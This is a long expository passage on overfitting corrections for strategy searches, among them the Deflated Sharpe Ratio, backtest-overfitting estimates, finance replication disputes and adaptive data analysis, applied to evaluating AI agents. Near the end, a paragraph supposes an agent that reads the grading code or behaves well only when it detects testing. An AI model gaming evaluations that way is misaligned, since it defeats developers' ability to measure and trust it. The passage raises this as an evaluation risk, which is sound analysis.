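An investor can also ask, before looking at any results, how many strategies can reasonably be tested on a given price history. Even a simple search can find a strategy with an impressive record on random prices. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, ran 400 such searches. They varied the day of the month on which a strategy bought or sold and the rules for closing the position. The winning strategies' annual Sharpe ratios were centred at 0.9 on the prices used in the search and at zero on new random prices.

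A worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√*y* when an analyst measures it over *y* years. If *M* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, the best of *N* independent worthless strategies will have an average Sharpe ratio of *M*/√*y*. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, set this equal to a Sharpe ratio *R* that would impress an investor and solve for the number of years:

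*y* = (*M*/*R*)².

They call the result the *minimum backtest length*. For 45 strategies *M* is 2.24, so with *R* = 1 the minimum is 5.0 years. Someone with five years of daily data can therefore try about 45 independent variations before the best is expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. With two years of data, they can try only about seven. A simpler formula, 2 ln *N*/*R*², gives an upper limit on the minimum, 7.6 years for 45 strategies.

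Recording prices more often doesn't increase the number of variations the data can support. Five years of data support about 45 variations whether the prices are monthly or daily, because the average return over a period depends on the prices at its start and end, however many the analyst records in between.

Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 variations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1, but this overstates their result. Each worthless strategy has a 1.3 percent chance of reaching 1 over five years, so the best of 45 has a 44 percent chance. The average of the best score is higher than its median because occasional very lucky winners pull it up. The chance reaches 95 percent at about 235 variations, and an investor who wants no more than a 5 percent chance of being fooled can try only four. The minimum backtest length is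 therefore a warning about short histories, but a backtest that exceeds it may still have succeeded by luck, and Bailey and colleagues call the minimum necessary but not sufficient.

For agents, the same reasoning gives a minimum number of scenarios. If all the candidates have a true pass rate *p*, and the developer will accept an average inflation of *d*, each candidate needs

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*M*/*d*)²

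scenarios. With 150 independent agents that pass 90 percent of the time, keeping the inflation to one percentage point takes about 6,300 scenarios per agent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, it takes about 1,600. Developers are better placed than investors here, because they can often write more scenarios and don't have to wait years for them.

This formula relies on the normal curve, which fits rare harms poorly. If each of the 150 agents causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios on average, about 100 of them will cause no harm in a test of 400 scenarios. Those agents tie for the best possible harm score, zero, so searching through more agents cannot improve it.

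### Deriving the Deflated Sharpe Ratio

The minimum backtest length treats every strategy as a draw from the same normal distribution. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) propose a measure that also uses the winning strategy's own returns, including how far they depart from normality. Its threshold is the Sharpe ratio expected from the best trial by luck alone. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is the estimated probability that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals this threshold would score lower than the winner did.

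To derive it, start with the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio. Let *SR* be the Sharpe ratio of *T* daily returns. Luck affects both their average and their standard deviation. To a good approximation,

error in *SR* = *a* − (*SR*/2) × *b*,

where *a* is the error in the average, measured in standard deviations of daily returns, and *b* is the proportional error in the variance. If the days are independent, *a* has a variance of 1/*T*, *b* has a variance of (γ₄ − 1)/*T*, and their covariance is γ₃/*T*. Here γ₃ is the *skewness* of the returns, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative when the extreme days are mostly losses. The *kurtosis*, γ₄, measures how much extreme days contribute to the variation and equals 3 for the normal distribution. Combining these terms gives

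variance of *SR* ≈ (1 − γ₃*SR* + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)*SR*²)/*T*.

For a strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio, negative skewness and high kurtosis in its returns both raise the variance of the estimated ratio, so the same track record is weaker evidence of skill.

The next ingredient is the threshold, which scales the expected maximum *M* to the spread of the trials:

*SR*₀ = √*V* × *M*.

*V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, and the *N* used to calculate *M* is now the effective number of trials. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio measures how far the winner is above this threshold in standard errors, using *T* − 1 in place of *T*, and converts the distance to a probability:

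DSR = Φ((*SR* − *SR*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃*SR* + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)*SR*²)).

Φ is the normal distribution function, so a winner exactly at the threshold gets 0.5. Analysts commonly require at least 0.95.

### A worked example

Suppose the best of 100 trials has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily data (1,250 days), and its returns are normal. The trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is 2.53, so the annual threshold is 0.5 × 2.53, or 1.27.

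The formula uses daily figures, so both Sharpe ratios must be divided by √250, which gives 0.0949 for the winner and 0.0800 for the threshold. The difference, 0.0148, times √1,249 is 0.525. The denominator is 1.002, and Φ(0.525/1.002) is 0.70. If the analyst had tried only this strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the result above 0.999.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for returns with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, typical of a strategy with many small gains and a few large losses.

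| Trials | Annual threshold | DSR with normal returns | DSR with skewness −3 and kurtosis 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The number of trials matters far more here than the shape of the returns. With 100 trials, the extreme returns lower the result only from 0.70 to 0.67. With 1,000 trials, they raise it slightly, because the winner is already below the threshold and a larger standard error moves the result up toward 0.5.

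The Deflated Sharpe Ratio accounts only for extreme returns that are already in the sample. Suppose a strategy earns 6 percent a year above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 4 percent, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.5, but loses 60 percent about once every ten years. Its long-run average gain is roughly zero. It has about a 60 percent chance of avoiding the loss for five years. If it does, its returns may look normal and its Deflated Sharpe Ratio will be 0.70, the same as for a strategy with no hidden risk.

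The formula also assumes that returns are independent from day to day. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*, López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) later worked out how the standard error changes when volatile days cluster.

### Reading the Deflated Sharpe Ratio

A Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.70 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was exactly at the threshold would have scored lower than this one 70 percent of the time. It does not mean that this strategy has a 70 percent chance of being skilled. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list confusing p-values with the probability that an investment works among the five common errors in judging Sharpe ratios.

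A requirement of 0.95 is also stricter than it looks. Suppose 100 independent strategies are all worthless, and their Sharpe ratios differ only by sampling error. The best of them will score 2.53 standard errors above zero on average. The test uses that average as its threshold and requires the winner to beat it by another 1.64, so the winner needs about 4.2 standard errors, compared with 3.3 under Bonferroni's rule. The chance of a false positive is therefore about 0.15 percent, rather than the 5 percent that 0.95 suggests. This protects investors well but makes real skill harder to detect.

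The result depends heavily on *V*. If the trials in the example had a variance of 0.5 instead of a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold would be 1.79 and the strategy would fall well short of it. *V* also combines sampling error with any real differences in skill, and the threshold is the score to expect from the best of *N* draws with that much spread. So if true Sharpe ratios follow a normal curve, the winner's result will usually be near 0.5 even when most of the differences are real. A strategy needs to stand out from the rest of the search to get a high result. That requirement is reasonable if nearly all the others are worthless.

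The trials in a search don't always have Sharpe ratios. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials, most of which measured something else, so it calculated *V* from the formula for sampling error. With only 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of the strategies came close to that, but a test that short could hardly have confirmed a good one.

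To estimate *N*, analysts must account for overlap between the trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* does this using the eigenvalues of the correlations between the settings tried, which show how many separate directions the search explored. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) reports ordinary performance figures and intervals and states that they apply only to the strategies in the study, which is more honest than putting a guess for *N* into the formula.

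Some automated searches use a fixed hurdle instead. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that keeps strategies whose average is at least three standard errors above zero, no matter how many it has tried. Under Bonferroni's rule, that hurdle is right for about 37 trials and too low for a longer search.

### Deflating an agent's pass rate

For an agent, the pass rate would replace the Sharpe ratio. The skewness and kurtosis terms would drop out because the pass rate alone determines the distribution of pass-or-fail results. The standard error would be the usual √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Finance has a natural baseline, a strategy with no skill, but pass rates don't, so the developer would have to choose one, such as the candidates' average or the current agent's score.

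The assumption that nearly all candidates are worthless fits agents badly. In the earlier example, the true pass rates of 150 agents had a standard deviation of 1.5 points around 90 percent, and sampling error was the same size. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the threshold is about 95.6 percent, equal to the winner's average score. The winner would typically get a result near 0.5, although its true pass rate is on average 2.8 points higher than that of the other agents. If the developer calculates *V* from sampling error alone, as *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* did, the threshold falls to 94.0 percent and the typical result rises to around 0.9.

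The formula can fail completely when applied to harm scores. If an agent has no recorded harms, its estimated standard error is zero, so its distance from any threshold, measured in standard errors, is infinite. The formula then gives a result of complete certainty, whether the developer ran four scenarios or 400.

Gencay suggests replacing the Deflated Sharpe Ratio outside finance. For a coding agent, the replacement would be performance on hidden tests, judged against the number of candidate programs the agent scored on the visible tests. For an agent that searches for scientific hypotheses, it would be control of the false discovery rate over every hypothesis the agent scored. Both proposals still require a complete *trial ledger*, a record of every trial in the search, but drop the ratio's assumptions about returns.

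### The probability of backtest overfitting

The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the chance that the candidate ranked first on one part of the data falls below the median on the rest. It measures how well a search chooses, where the Deflated Sharpe Ratio judges the strategy it chose. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, estimate it by *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation*:

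1. Put the returns of all *N* strategies in a table, with a row for each day and a column for each strategy.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping the days in order. Sixteen blocks is the usual choice.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy with the best score on them.
4. Rank that strategy's score on the other half, from 1 for the worst of the *N* strategies to *N* for the best. Divide the rank by *N* + 1 and call the result ω.
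5. Calculate the *logit*, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the strategy falls below the median.
6. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. The share of negative logits is the estimate.

An example with four strategies and four years can be worked by hand. Each year is a block, and each strategy's score is its total return.

| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
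| A | 8% | 7% | −2% | −1% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| C | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| D | 0% | −1% | 2% | 3% |

There are six ways to choose two years out of four. In years 1 and 2, for example, A did best with 15 percent, but in years 3 and 4 it lost 3 percent and came last. Its rank is therefore 1, and ω is 1/5.

| Years used to choose | Best strategy | Rank in the other years | ω | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
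| 1 and 2 | A | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | B | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 1 and 4 | A | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 2 and 3 | B | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 2 and 4 | B | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

Three of the six logits are negative, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 0.5. The strategy that did best in two years of returns landed in the better half in the other two years only half the time. The estimate evaluates the selection method, so it doesn't show that B, the best strategy over all four years, is bad. In three of the four splits where B was selected, it landed in the better half in the other two years.

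If strategies are worthless and their returns are independent, the estimated probability of overfitting averages 50 percent, because past luck doesn't predict future rank. Bailey and colleagues tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices. The best version had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, about the average for the best of 100 independent worthless strategies, and the estimated probability of overfitting was 55 percent. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the estimated probability fell to 13 percent.

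The estimate can be far above 0.5 when good results in one half tend to come with bad results in the other. In another simulation, Bailey and colleagues adjusted 99 strategies to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full period and gave a 100th a ratio of 1. The estimates were between 0.7 and 0.8, partly because the adjustment forces any strategy that is lucky in one half to be unlucky in the other.

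### How far to trust the estimate

Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits. Bailey and colleagues treat these splits as independent and calculate that the standard error of the estimate is below 0.0045. Koshiyama and Firoozye object that the same blocks appear in the test half repeatedly, so the results are highly correlated and the usual standard errors are wrong. They add that the method keeps the blocks in order but can separate neighbouring periods, which disrupts patterns that last longer than a block.

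The error can be very large when there are few strategies. Suppose a search compares two equally good strategies. If one happens to be far ahead over the whole history, it will usually lead in both halves of a split, and the estimate will be close to 0. If they finish level, the leader in one half must trail in the other, and the estimate will be close to 1. Across possible histories, the estimate is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is about 0.29, more than 60 times the stated limit, and cutting the same history into more blocks doesn't reduce it. Bailey and colleagues recommend using many more than ten strategies, which probably reduces the error.

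They also checked the method against a theoretical calculation for a range of simulated searches. The average absolute difference was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9, and the method nearly always overestimated overfitting. But each comparison used the mean estimate over 1,000 simulated histories, so the check shows that the method is roughly right on average, not how accurate it is on the single history an investor has.

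The estimate also depends on which strategies are in the table. Leaving out failed trials makes it misleadingly low. Adding hopeless strategies does too, because the winner then easily beats the median. A group of equally good strategies will get a high estimate even though all of them are worth having. Bailey and colleagues warn against searching for a strategy with a low estimate, because the search could then overfit the estimate too.

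For agents, a developer would replace blocks of days with blocks of scenarios, and Sharpe ratios with pass rates. The calculation carries over more easily than the Deflated Sharpe Ratio because it doesn't require a normal curve, a standard error or a zero point. The developer should keep all scenarios from one template in the same block, or the test half will contain near-copies of the scenarios used for choosing.

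The estimate would be less useful to a developer than to an investor, because it concerns only rank. If 150 agents are equally honest, the estimate will average about 0.5, yet the developer loses nothing by releasing whichever one came first. If all of them are dangerous, the estimate can still be close to zero if one is consistently less dangerous than the rest. When a harm is so rare that 100 agents have no recorded cases, they tie for first place, and the estimate depends on how the developer breaks the tie.

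## What the corrections found in real strategy searches

Researchers can compare a strategy's backtested performance with its performance on later market data. Strategies usually did worse on the later data, but the size of the drop varied widely depending on who ran the search and how.

### From backtest to live trading

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write and backtest trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance. Algorithms also fell further short of their backtests when users had run more backtests on them. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, though users with weak ideas may also need more attempts.

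The prediction was poor partly because the test lasted only six months. Over that period, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only about 11 percent of the variation in six-month results. But noise was not the only cause, because a machine-learning model that also used other features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest past loss, explained 17 percent of the variation among algorithms it had not seen.

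Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez of about 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio was 73 percent lower in live trading than in its backtest. The drop was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, probably because a complex strategy has more settings to tune, and each setting tried is another trial.

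### Published predictors of stock returns

For decades, academics have searched the same market history for *predictors*, company characteristics that tend to precede higher returns, such as a low share price relative to profits. To test one, they simulate a portfolio that buys the stocks ranked highest on it and bets against those ranked lowest. They report a *t-statistic*, the portfolio's average return divided by its standard error, and by convention call the predictor significant if this is above about 2.

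McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 published predictors and followed them past the end of the original data. Returns were 26 percent lower after the original data ended but before publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. They treat 26 percent as an upper limit on the effect of searching, and attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. In support, they found that returns stayed higher among stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where investors have more trouble eliminating the profits by trading.

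The 26 percent figure has a standard error of around 10 percentage points, according to Chen and Zimmermann (2022) in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, so searching could account for anything from none to 46 percent of the published returns. Only this first drop has an obvious counterpart for AI agents, because an agent doesn't become less honest when other people start using it.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the fund manager CFM, examined a large set of published predictors and found that Sharpe ratios fell more for newer ones. Its abstract reports that the year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the differences in these declines, and that the decline grew by 5 percentage points with each later year. Faster trading on new research or heavier searching could explain this. Sharpe ratios also fell more for predictors that took more steps to calculate,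 which suggests heavier searching.

### Combining the best signals

So far the winner has been a single candidate, but fund managers often combine several signals, such as high profits, steady growth and low debt. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, showed that this makes the inflation much worse. He gave stocks random scores, which cannot predict anything, and built strategies from the scores that happened to do well on real stock returns.

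If *k* uncorrelated signals each have a t-statistic of *t*, an equal mix of them has a t-statistic of about *t*√*k*, because the average return stays the same while the noise partly cancels. Five worthless signals with t-statistics of 1 therefore combine into one with a "significant" t-statistic of 2.2. A researcher can produce this effect without discarding any signals, just by reversing those that lost money in the past.

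Discarding the weak signals as well adds a second bias. For an equal mix of the best few signals, the table shows how many single signals a researcher would have to try, keeping only the best one, before that signal needed the same significance threshold as the mix.

| Signals tried | Best 2 combined | Best 3 combined | Best 5 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 164 | 426 |
| 20 | 227 | 1,250 | 12,000 |
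| 50 | 1,360 | 17,500 | 900,000 |

Combining the best three of 20 signals is thus like picking the single best of 1,250, and the t-statistic must exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Novy-Marx's rule of thumb is that combining the best *k* of *n* signals is almost as bad as picking the best of *n*ᵏ. That gives 8,000 here, which is far too high, but the threshold grows so slowly with the count that it rises only to 4.5.

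A developer might similarly combine the three training changes that scored best out of 20. This differs from mixing strategies, where the combined backtest is the average of the parts' backtests and all of their luck carries over. The developer has to evaluate the combined agent again, so only luck tied to the particular scenarios can carry over. Novy-Marx's advice to test what each component contributes by itself still applies.

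### Are most published predictors false?

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2016), Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu gathered 316 factors (a term that includes predictors) from published and working papers. According to CXO Advisory, an investment-research service, they found that top journals published about one new factor a year in the 1980s and 18 a year between 2004 and 2012. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false.

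Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang then retested 452 predictors, reducing the influence of tiny companies, which make up 61 percent of stocks but only 3 percent of the market's value. According to *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)* (2026), 65 percent of the predictors missed the ordinary threshold of 1.96, and 82 percent missed a threshold of 2.78 that allowed for multiple testing.

In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) started from the 35 percent pass rate and changed one thing at a time.

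| Change | Share of predictors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Hou, Xue and Zhang | 35% |
| Longer history, 15 more predictors, different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
| Drop predictors the original papers had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return that market risk alone would earn | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard multiple-testing correction | 75.6% |
| Replace that correction with a Bayesian model | 82.4% |

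The multiple-testing correction lowered the result by about 7 points. Adjusting for market risk raised it by 21, so the choice of what to measure had about three times as large an effect as the correction.

Andrew Chen's *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2021) gives a simple upper limit on the share of findings that are false. A worthless predictor has about a 5 percent chance of a t-statistic above 2 or below −2. If a share *S* of all predictors ever tried have t-statistics in that range, at most 5%/*S* of the predictors in that range are worthless.

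Nobody knows *S*, because researchers rarely publish their failures. Chen instead uses 29,000 strategies built mechanically from accounting figures, with no theory behind them. A third of them had t-statistics beyond 2. If finance researchers do at least as well as this mechanical search, no more than 15 percent of their significant findings are false. Among worthless strategies, 38 percent should have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 21.5 percent of the mechanical strategies did, so at most 56 percent of them can be worthless. This lowers the limit on false findings to 9 percent.

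These limits apply to portfolios that hold equal amounts of every stock. When Chen weights stocks by company size, the refined limit on the false share rises to 41 percent for raw returns, or 22 percent after adjusting for market risk. A real predictor can also be useless to an investor. Chen cites work finding that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after trading costs.

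Part of the dispute is about what "false" means. In their conclusion, Harvey, Liu and Zhu count a factor as false if it fails a correction, and 158 of their 296 significant published factors failed Bonferroni's. But a factor that fails a strict test isn't necessarily false. Chen shows that in Harvey, Liu and Zhu's own preferred model, only about 9 percent of the factors with t-statistics above 2 are false. A threshold of 2.27 would lower this to 5 percent, and one of 2.95 to 1 percent. Choosing the well-known threshold of 3 therefore means tolerating very few false positives. It also means excluding many real factors, since Chen and Zimmermann calculate that 81 percent of the factors with t-statistics between 1.96 and 3 in that model are real.

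### Priors and unpublished trials

How far to discount a published result depends on the prior, the assumed distribution of true values. Chen and Zimmermann assume that true values, measured in standard errors, follow a normal curve around zero. If the curve's standard deviation were 1, shrinkage would cut every t-statistic in half. They estimate a standard deviation of about 3, which cuts them by only 10 percent. The estimate is high because 74 of the 207 predictors in their data have t-statistics above 4 and 26 have t-statistics above 6. A standard deviation of 1 would almost never produce t-statistics as large as 6.

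Harvey, Liu and Zhu use a different prior, in which many factors are worth exactly zero and the rest are positive. Chen and Zimmermann find that this prior implies an average discount of 13 percent, close to their own. Jensen and colleagues' prior also centres on zero. To keep failed factors missing from the data from distorting it, they re-estimated it using only later data or Harvey, Liu and Zhu's figures. Their replication rate fell from 82.4 to 81.5 percent, and to 79.8 percent with a deliberately harsher prior.

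So the discount for published findings is fairly stable across these priors, but the right threshold for new findings is harder to estimate. In *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2018), Chen argues that it depends on how many failures went unpublished, a number researchers can only extrapolate from the successes. Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao disagree in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?* (2026), where they derive a minimum threshold of 3 without assuming any number of tests.

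All of these estimates treat a published t-statistic as the result of one trial. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, object that it is often the best result from many versions a researcher tried, with the others left unreported. They prove that in this case the reported statistics alone are not enough to determine the share of false findings. Suppose each researcher tries ten independent versions of an idea and reports the best. A worthless idea now has a 40 percent chance of passing the threshold of 2, and Chen's limit becomes 40%/*S*, which can never fall below 40 percent because *S* cannot exceed 1.

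But ten hidden tries cannot explain the largest t-statistics. It would take about 500 million independent tries, on average, to find a worthless predictor with a t-statistic of 6. Hidden searching is a more plausible explanation for the 109 predictors with t-statistics between 2 and 4. It could also explain higher values when a predictor combines several signals. In Novy-Marx's analysis, a combination of the best five of 50 worthless signals needs a t-statistic above about 5.4 to count as significant.

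Returns from after the original data ended can be used to test how many published predictors are false, without any assumption about the search. If half of the predictors had been worthless but had looked as profitable as the others, average returns would have dropped by at least 50 percent as soon as the original data ended. McLean and Pontiff found a drop of 26 percent, which is more than two standard errors below 50 percent. The test is imperfect because authors and referees may have known how a predictor was doing between the end of the original data and publication, but Jensen and colleagues' results from 93 countries support the same conclusion. The claim that most stock predictors are false therefore looks wrong, though the exact share remains unknown.

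That conclusion doesn't hold for every search, even within finance. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) tested 108 bond signals in four versions each. After it corrected errors in the data, only 26 of the 432 results remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule.

### An AI agent with a trial ledger

Much of the argument over stock predictors exists because nobody kept records of the discarded trials. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) says disclosing those trials is the key to solving the problem and shows how to report them for one real strategy. Automated searches could record every trial, but they don't always use the record. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for stock predictors. To account for "thousands of implicit regressions", the system requires a t-statistic above 3 or below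 -3, a threshold that about three of 1,000 independent worthless predictors would pass by chance.

In Gencay's study, published in August 2026, a language model designs strategies by choosing from a fixed set of market measurements and trading rules, and it cannot write its own code. A single program backtests each valid design and adds it to the trial ledger, so the agent can't run an unrecorded trial. The ledger doesn't cover anything a person tried elsewhere before the search began.

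The main experiment used 453 large American stocks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, 99 of which were valid. It saw only their results for 2017 to 2021, the *design window*, and Gencay held back 2022 to 2025 for a fresh test. Including some comparison strategies, the ledger contained 102 trials.

The winner bought stocks that had recently fallen and bet against those that had risen, taking trading volume into account. Its Sharpe ratio in the design window was 1.69, against 1.15 for simply holding all the stocks. The best of 102 trials with that much spread in their Sharpe ratios should reach 1.21 by luck. The winner was 0.48 above this threshold, or about 1.07 standard errors over five years, which gives a Deflated Sharpe Ratio of 0.86. That is below the usual cutoff of 0.95, so Gencay's system did not certify it. In the held-back years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it earned 4.7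 percent in total, while holding all the stocks earned 40.8 percent.

The correction gave the right result, but narrowly. The 99 valid strategies used only 22 different combinations of measurements, and Gencay counted each near-duplicate as a full trial. With 22 effective trials and the same spread, the threshold would fall to about 0.93 and the Deflated Sharpe Ratio would rise to about 0.96, which is a pass. A complete ledger gives the true number of trials but doesn't establish how many were independent.

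Gencay repeated the search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, whose best strategy fell from a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 to −0.33. He also ran five smaller searches of 18 trials each with GPT-4.1. All five settled on the same kind of strategy, and the winners all made money in the held-back years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Their Deflated Sharpe Ratios had been only 0.15 to 0.29, so the correction rejected strategies that later did about as well as holding the stocks, which scored 0.60. Four good years don't rule out luck, but a strict correction can reject useful candidates along with lucky ones.

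Gencay is an independent researcher working alone, and he has not tested the design outside finance. His stock list consisted mostly of companies that still existed at the end of the period, which makes stock-picking strategies look better than they are. GPT-4.1 was also trained on text written as late as 2024, which may have included information about the held-back years. Both flaws should have helped the agent, so its failure is more convincing.

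### A strategy that could see tomorrow

Gencay also deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, which no real trader could have, and ran it through the same tests. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design window and 51.5 in the held-back years. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 1.00, and it also passed the check for backtest overfitting.

The tests failed to catch the strategy's use of the next day's returns because they check whether luck could explain a result, and luck could not explain this one. The fresh test failed too, because the strategy also had access to the next day's returns there. Gencay's remedy is to exclude such information from the inputs the agent can use to build a strategy.

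Real leaks are often harder to notice than one that produces a Sharpe ratio of 35. In the corporate bond study, a strategy of buying bonds that had risen over the previous year lost 0.13 percent a month. It appeared to make money when researchers filtered out extreme returns after the fact, which a trader could not have done. Another error gave a bond signal an absolute t-statistic of 4.46, well above Harvey, Liu and Zhu's threshold of 3. Correcting the error reduced the t-statistic to 0.51.

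An agent that can read the grading code, or that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested, would be much like the planted strategy. It would score well on any number of new scenarios with the same weakness, and no adjustment for the size of the search would lower its score by much. This is an argument by analogy, since Gencay planted only a trading strategy.

### A low risk of overfitting, then a collapse

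The winner that fell from 1.69 to 0.18 had an estimated probability of backtest overfitting of 0.01. That estimate used only the design window, and it implied that the search's top choice would almost always stay in the better half of the candidates.

According to Gencay, the strategy did stay near the top, even though it earned almost nothing, because most of the other candidates lost money in the held-back years. The estimate concerns only rank, so it doesn't show whether a strategy will earn the absolute return an investor needs.

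A strategy that was lucky throughout the design window can also get a low estimate, so a value of 0.01 is weak evidence about how it would perform in other years.

The estimate did better in a second experiment, on 39 funds that track shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. It was 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23, as the estimate suggested it would. Gencay calls the estimate coarse because that ledger had only 20 trials.

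### How much data a fair test needs

Gencay's system certifies a strategy if the 95 percent interval for its Sharpe ratio in the held-back years excludes zero. Over *y* years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of *R* has an expected t-statistic of about *R*√*y*. Setting this equal to 2 gives

*y* = (2/*R*)².

A good strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, needs about 11 years of returns for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. Even then, the measured t-statistic has only about an even chance of reaching 2. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes around 22 years.

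The four held-back years in the main experiment were therefore enough to confirm only exceptional strategies. The interval for the agent's winning strategy ran from −0.80 to 1.14, so the fresh test did not show that the strategy was worthless. In the experiment with 39 funds, Gencay held back nine years. A well-known strategy of buying whatever has been rising made 55 percent over that period but did not pass, with a t-statistic of 1.5. Holding the American stock market passed, as did holding all 39 funds. A portfolio with random weights made 23 percent, so a profit on fresh data is also weak evidence that a strategy works.

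Registering a single strategy in advance removes the penalty for searching, but it doesn't shorten the wait for results or make the strategy good. Gencay entered his own gold-trading system this way, as a search with one trial. The system had gained 34 percent from 2007 to 2016, but over the next nine years it lost 13 percent while gold rose 257 percent.

Developers can often collect evidence much faster. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 92 percent and its developer has to show that it beats a fixed standard of 90 percent. Testing it on about 1,700 independent scenarios gives the developer an 80 percent chance of showing this at the same significance level, and a developer who can write that many scenarios may be able to run them in a day.

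## Searches that learn from earlier scores

Bonferroni's rule and the finance tests suit a list of candidates drawn up without looking at the scores. In many searches, though, the developer or an AI agent designs each new candidate after studying the previous one's score. The number of trials then understates how many chances there were for a candidate to score well by luck.

Suppose a developer learns only whether each candidate passed. The second candidate may depend on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and eight possible fourth ones. In all, there are 1,023 candidates that a search of ten trials might have produced. To be safe, Bonferroni's rule has to cover all of them, so the winner must beat the standard by 3.9 standard errors instead of 2.6. If the developer sees exact scores on 400 scenarios, each trial has 401 possible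 results, and there are 160,801 possible third candidates.

The study of this problem is called *adaptive data analysis*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that correcting for many tests is easy when the list of candidates is known and independent of the test data, but that the same methods fail when the list depends on earlier results from those data. The problem arises because candidates are tested on the same scenarios. If each candidate runs on new scenarios, earlier scores give no information about the luck in later ones, and Bonferroni's rule works with the unadjusted number of trials.

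### How scores leak the answers

Even a single total per submission can leak a lot about a test. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, hides the answers to its test questions and gives each submission a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a competitor could exploit this when the answers are yes or no:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50 percent.
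3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept sets gave, and submit the result.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The competitor has learned nothing about the subject and will still score 50 percent on new questions. The table shows the expected scores on a reused test of 4,000 questions, the size Blum and Hardt used in their simulation.

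| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
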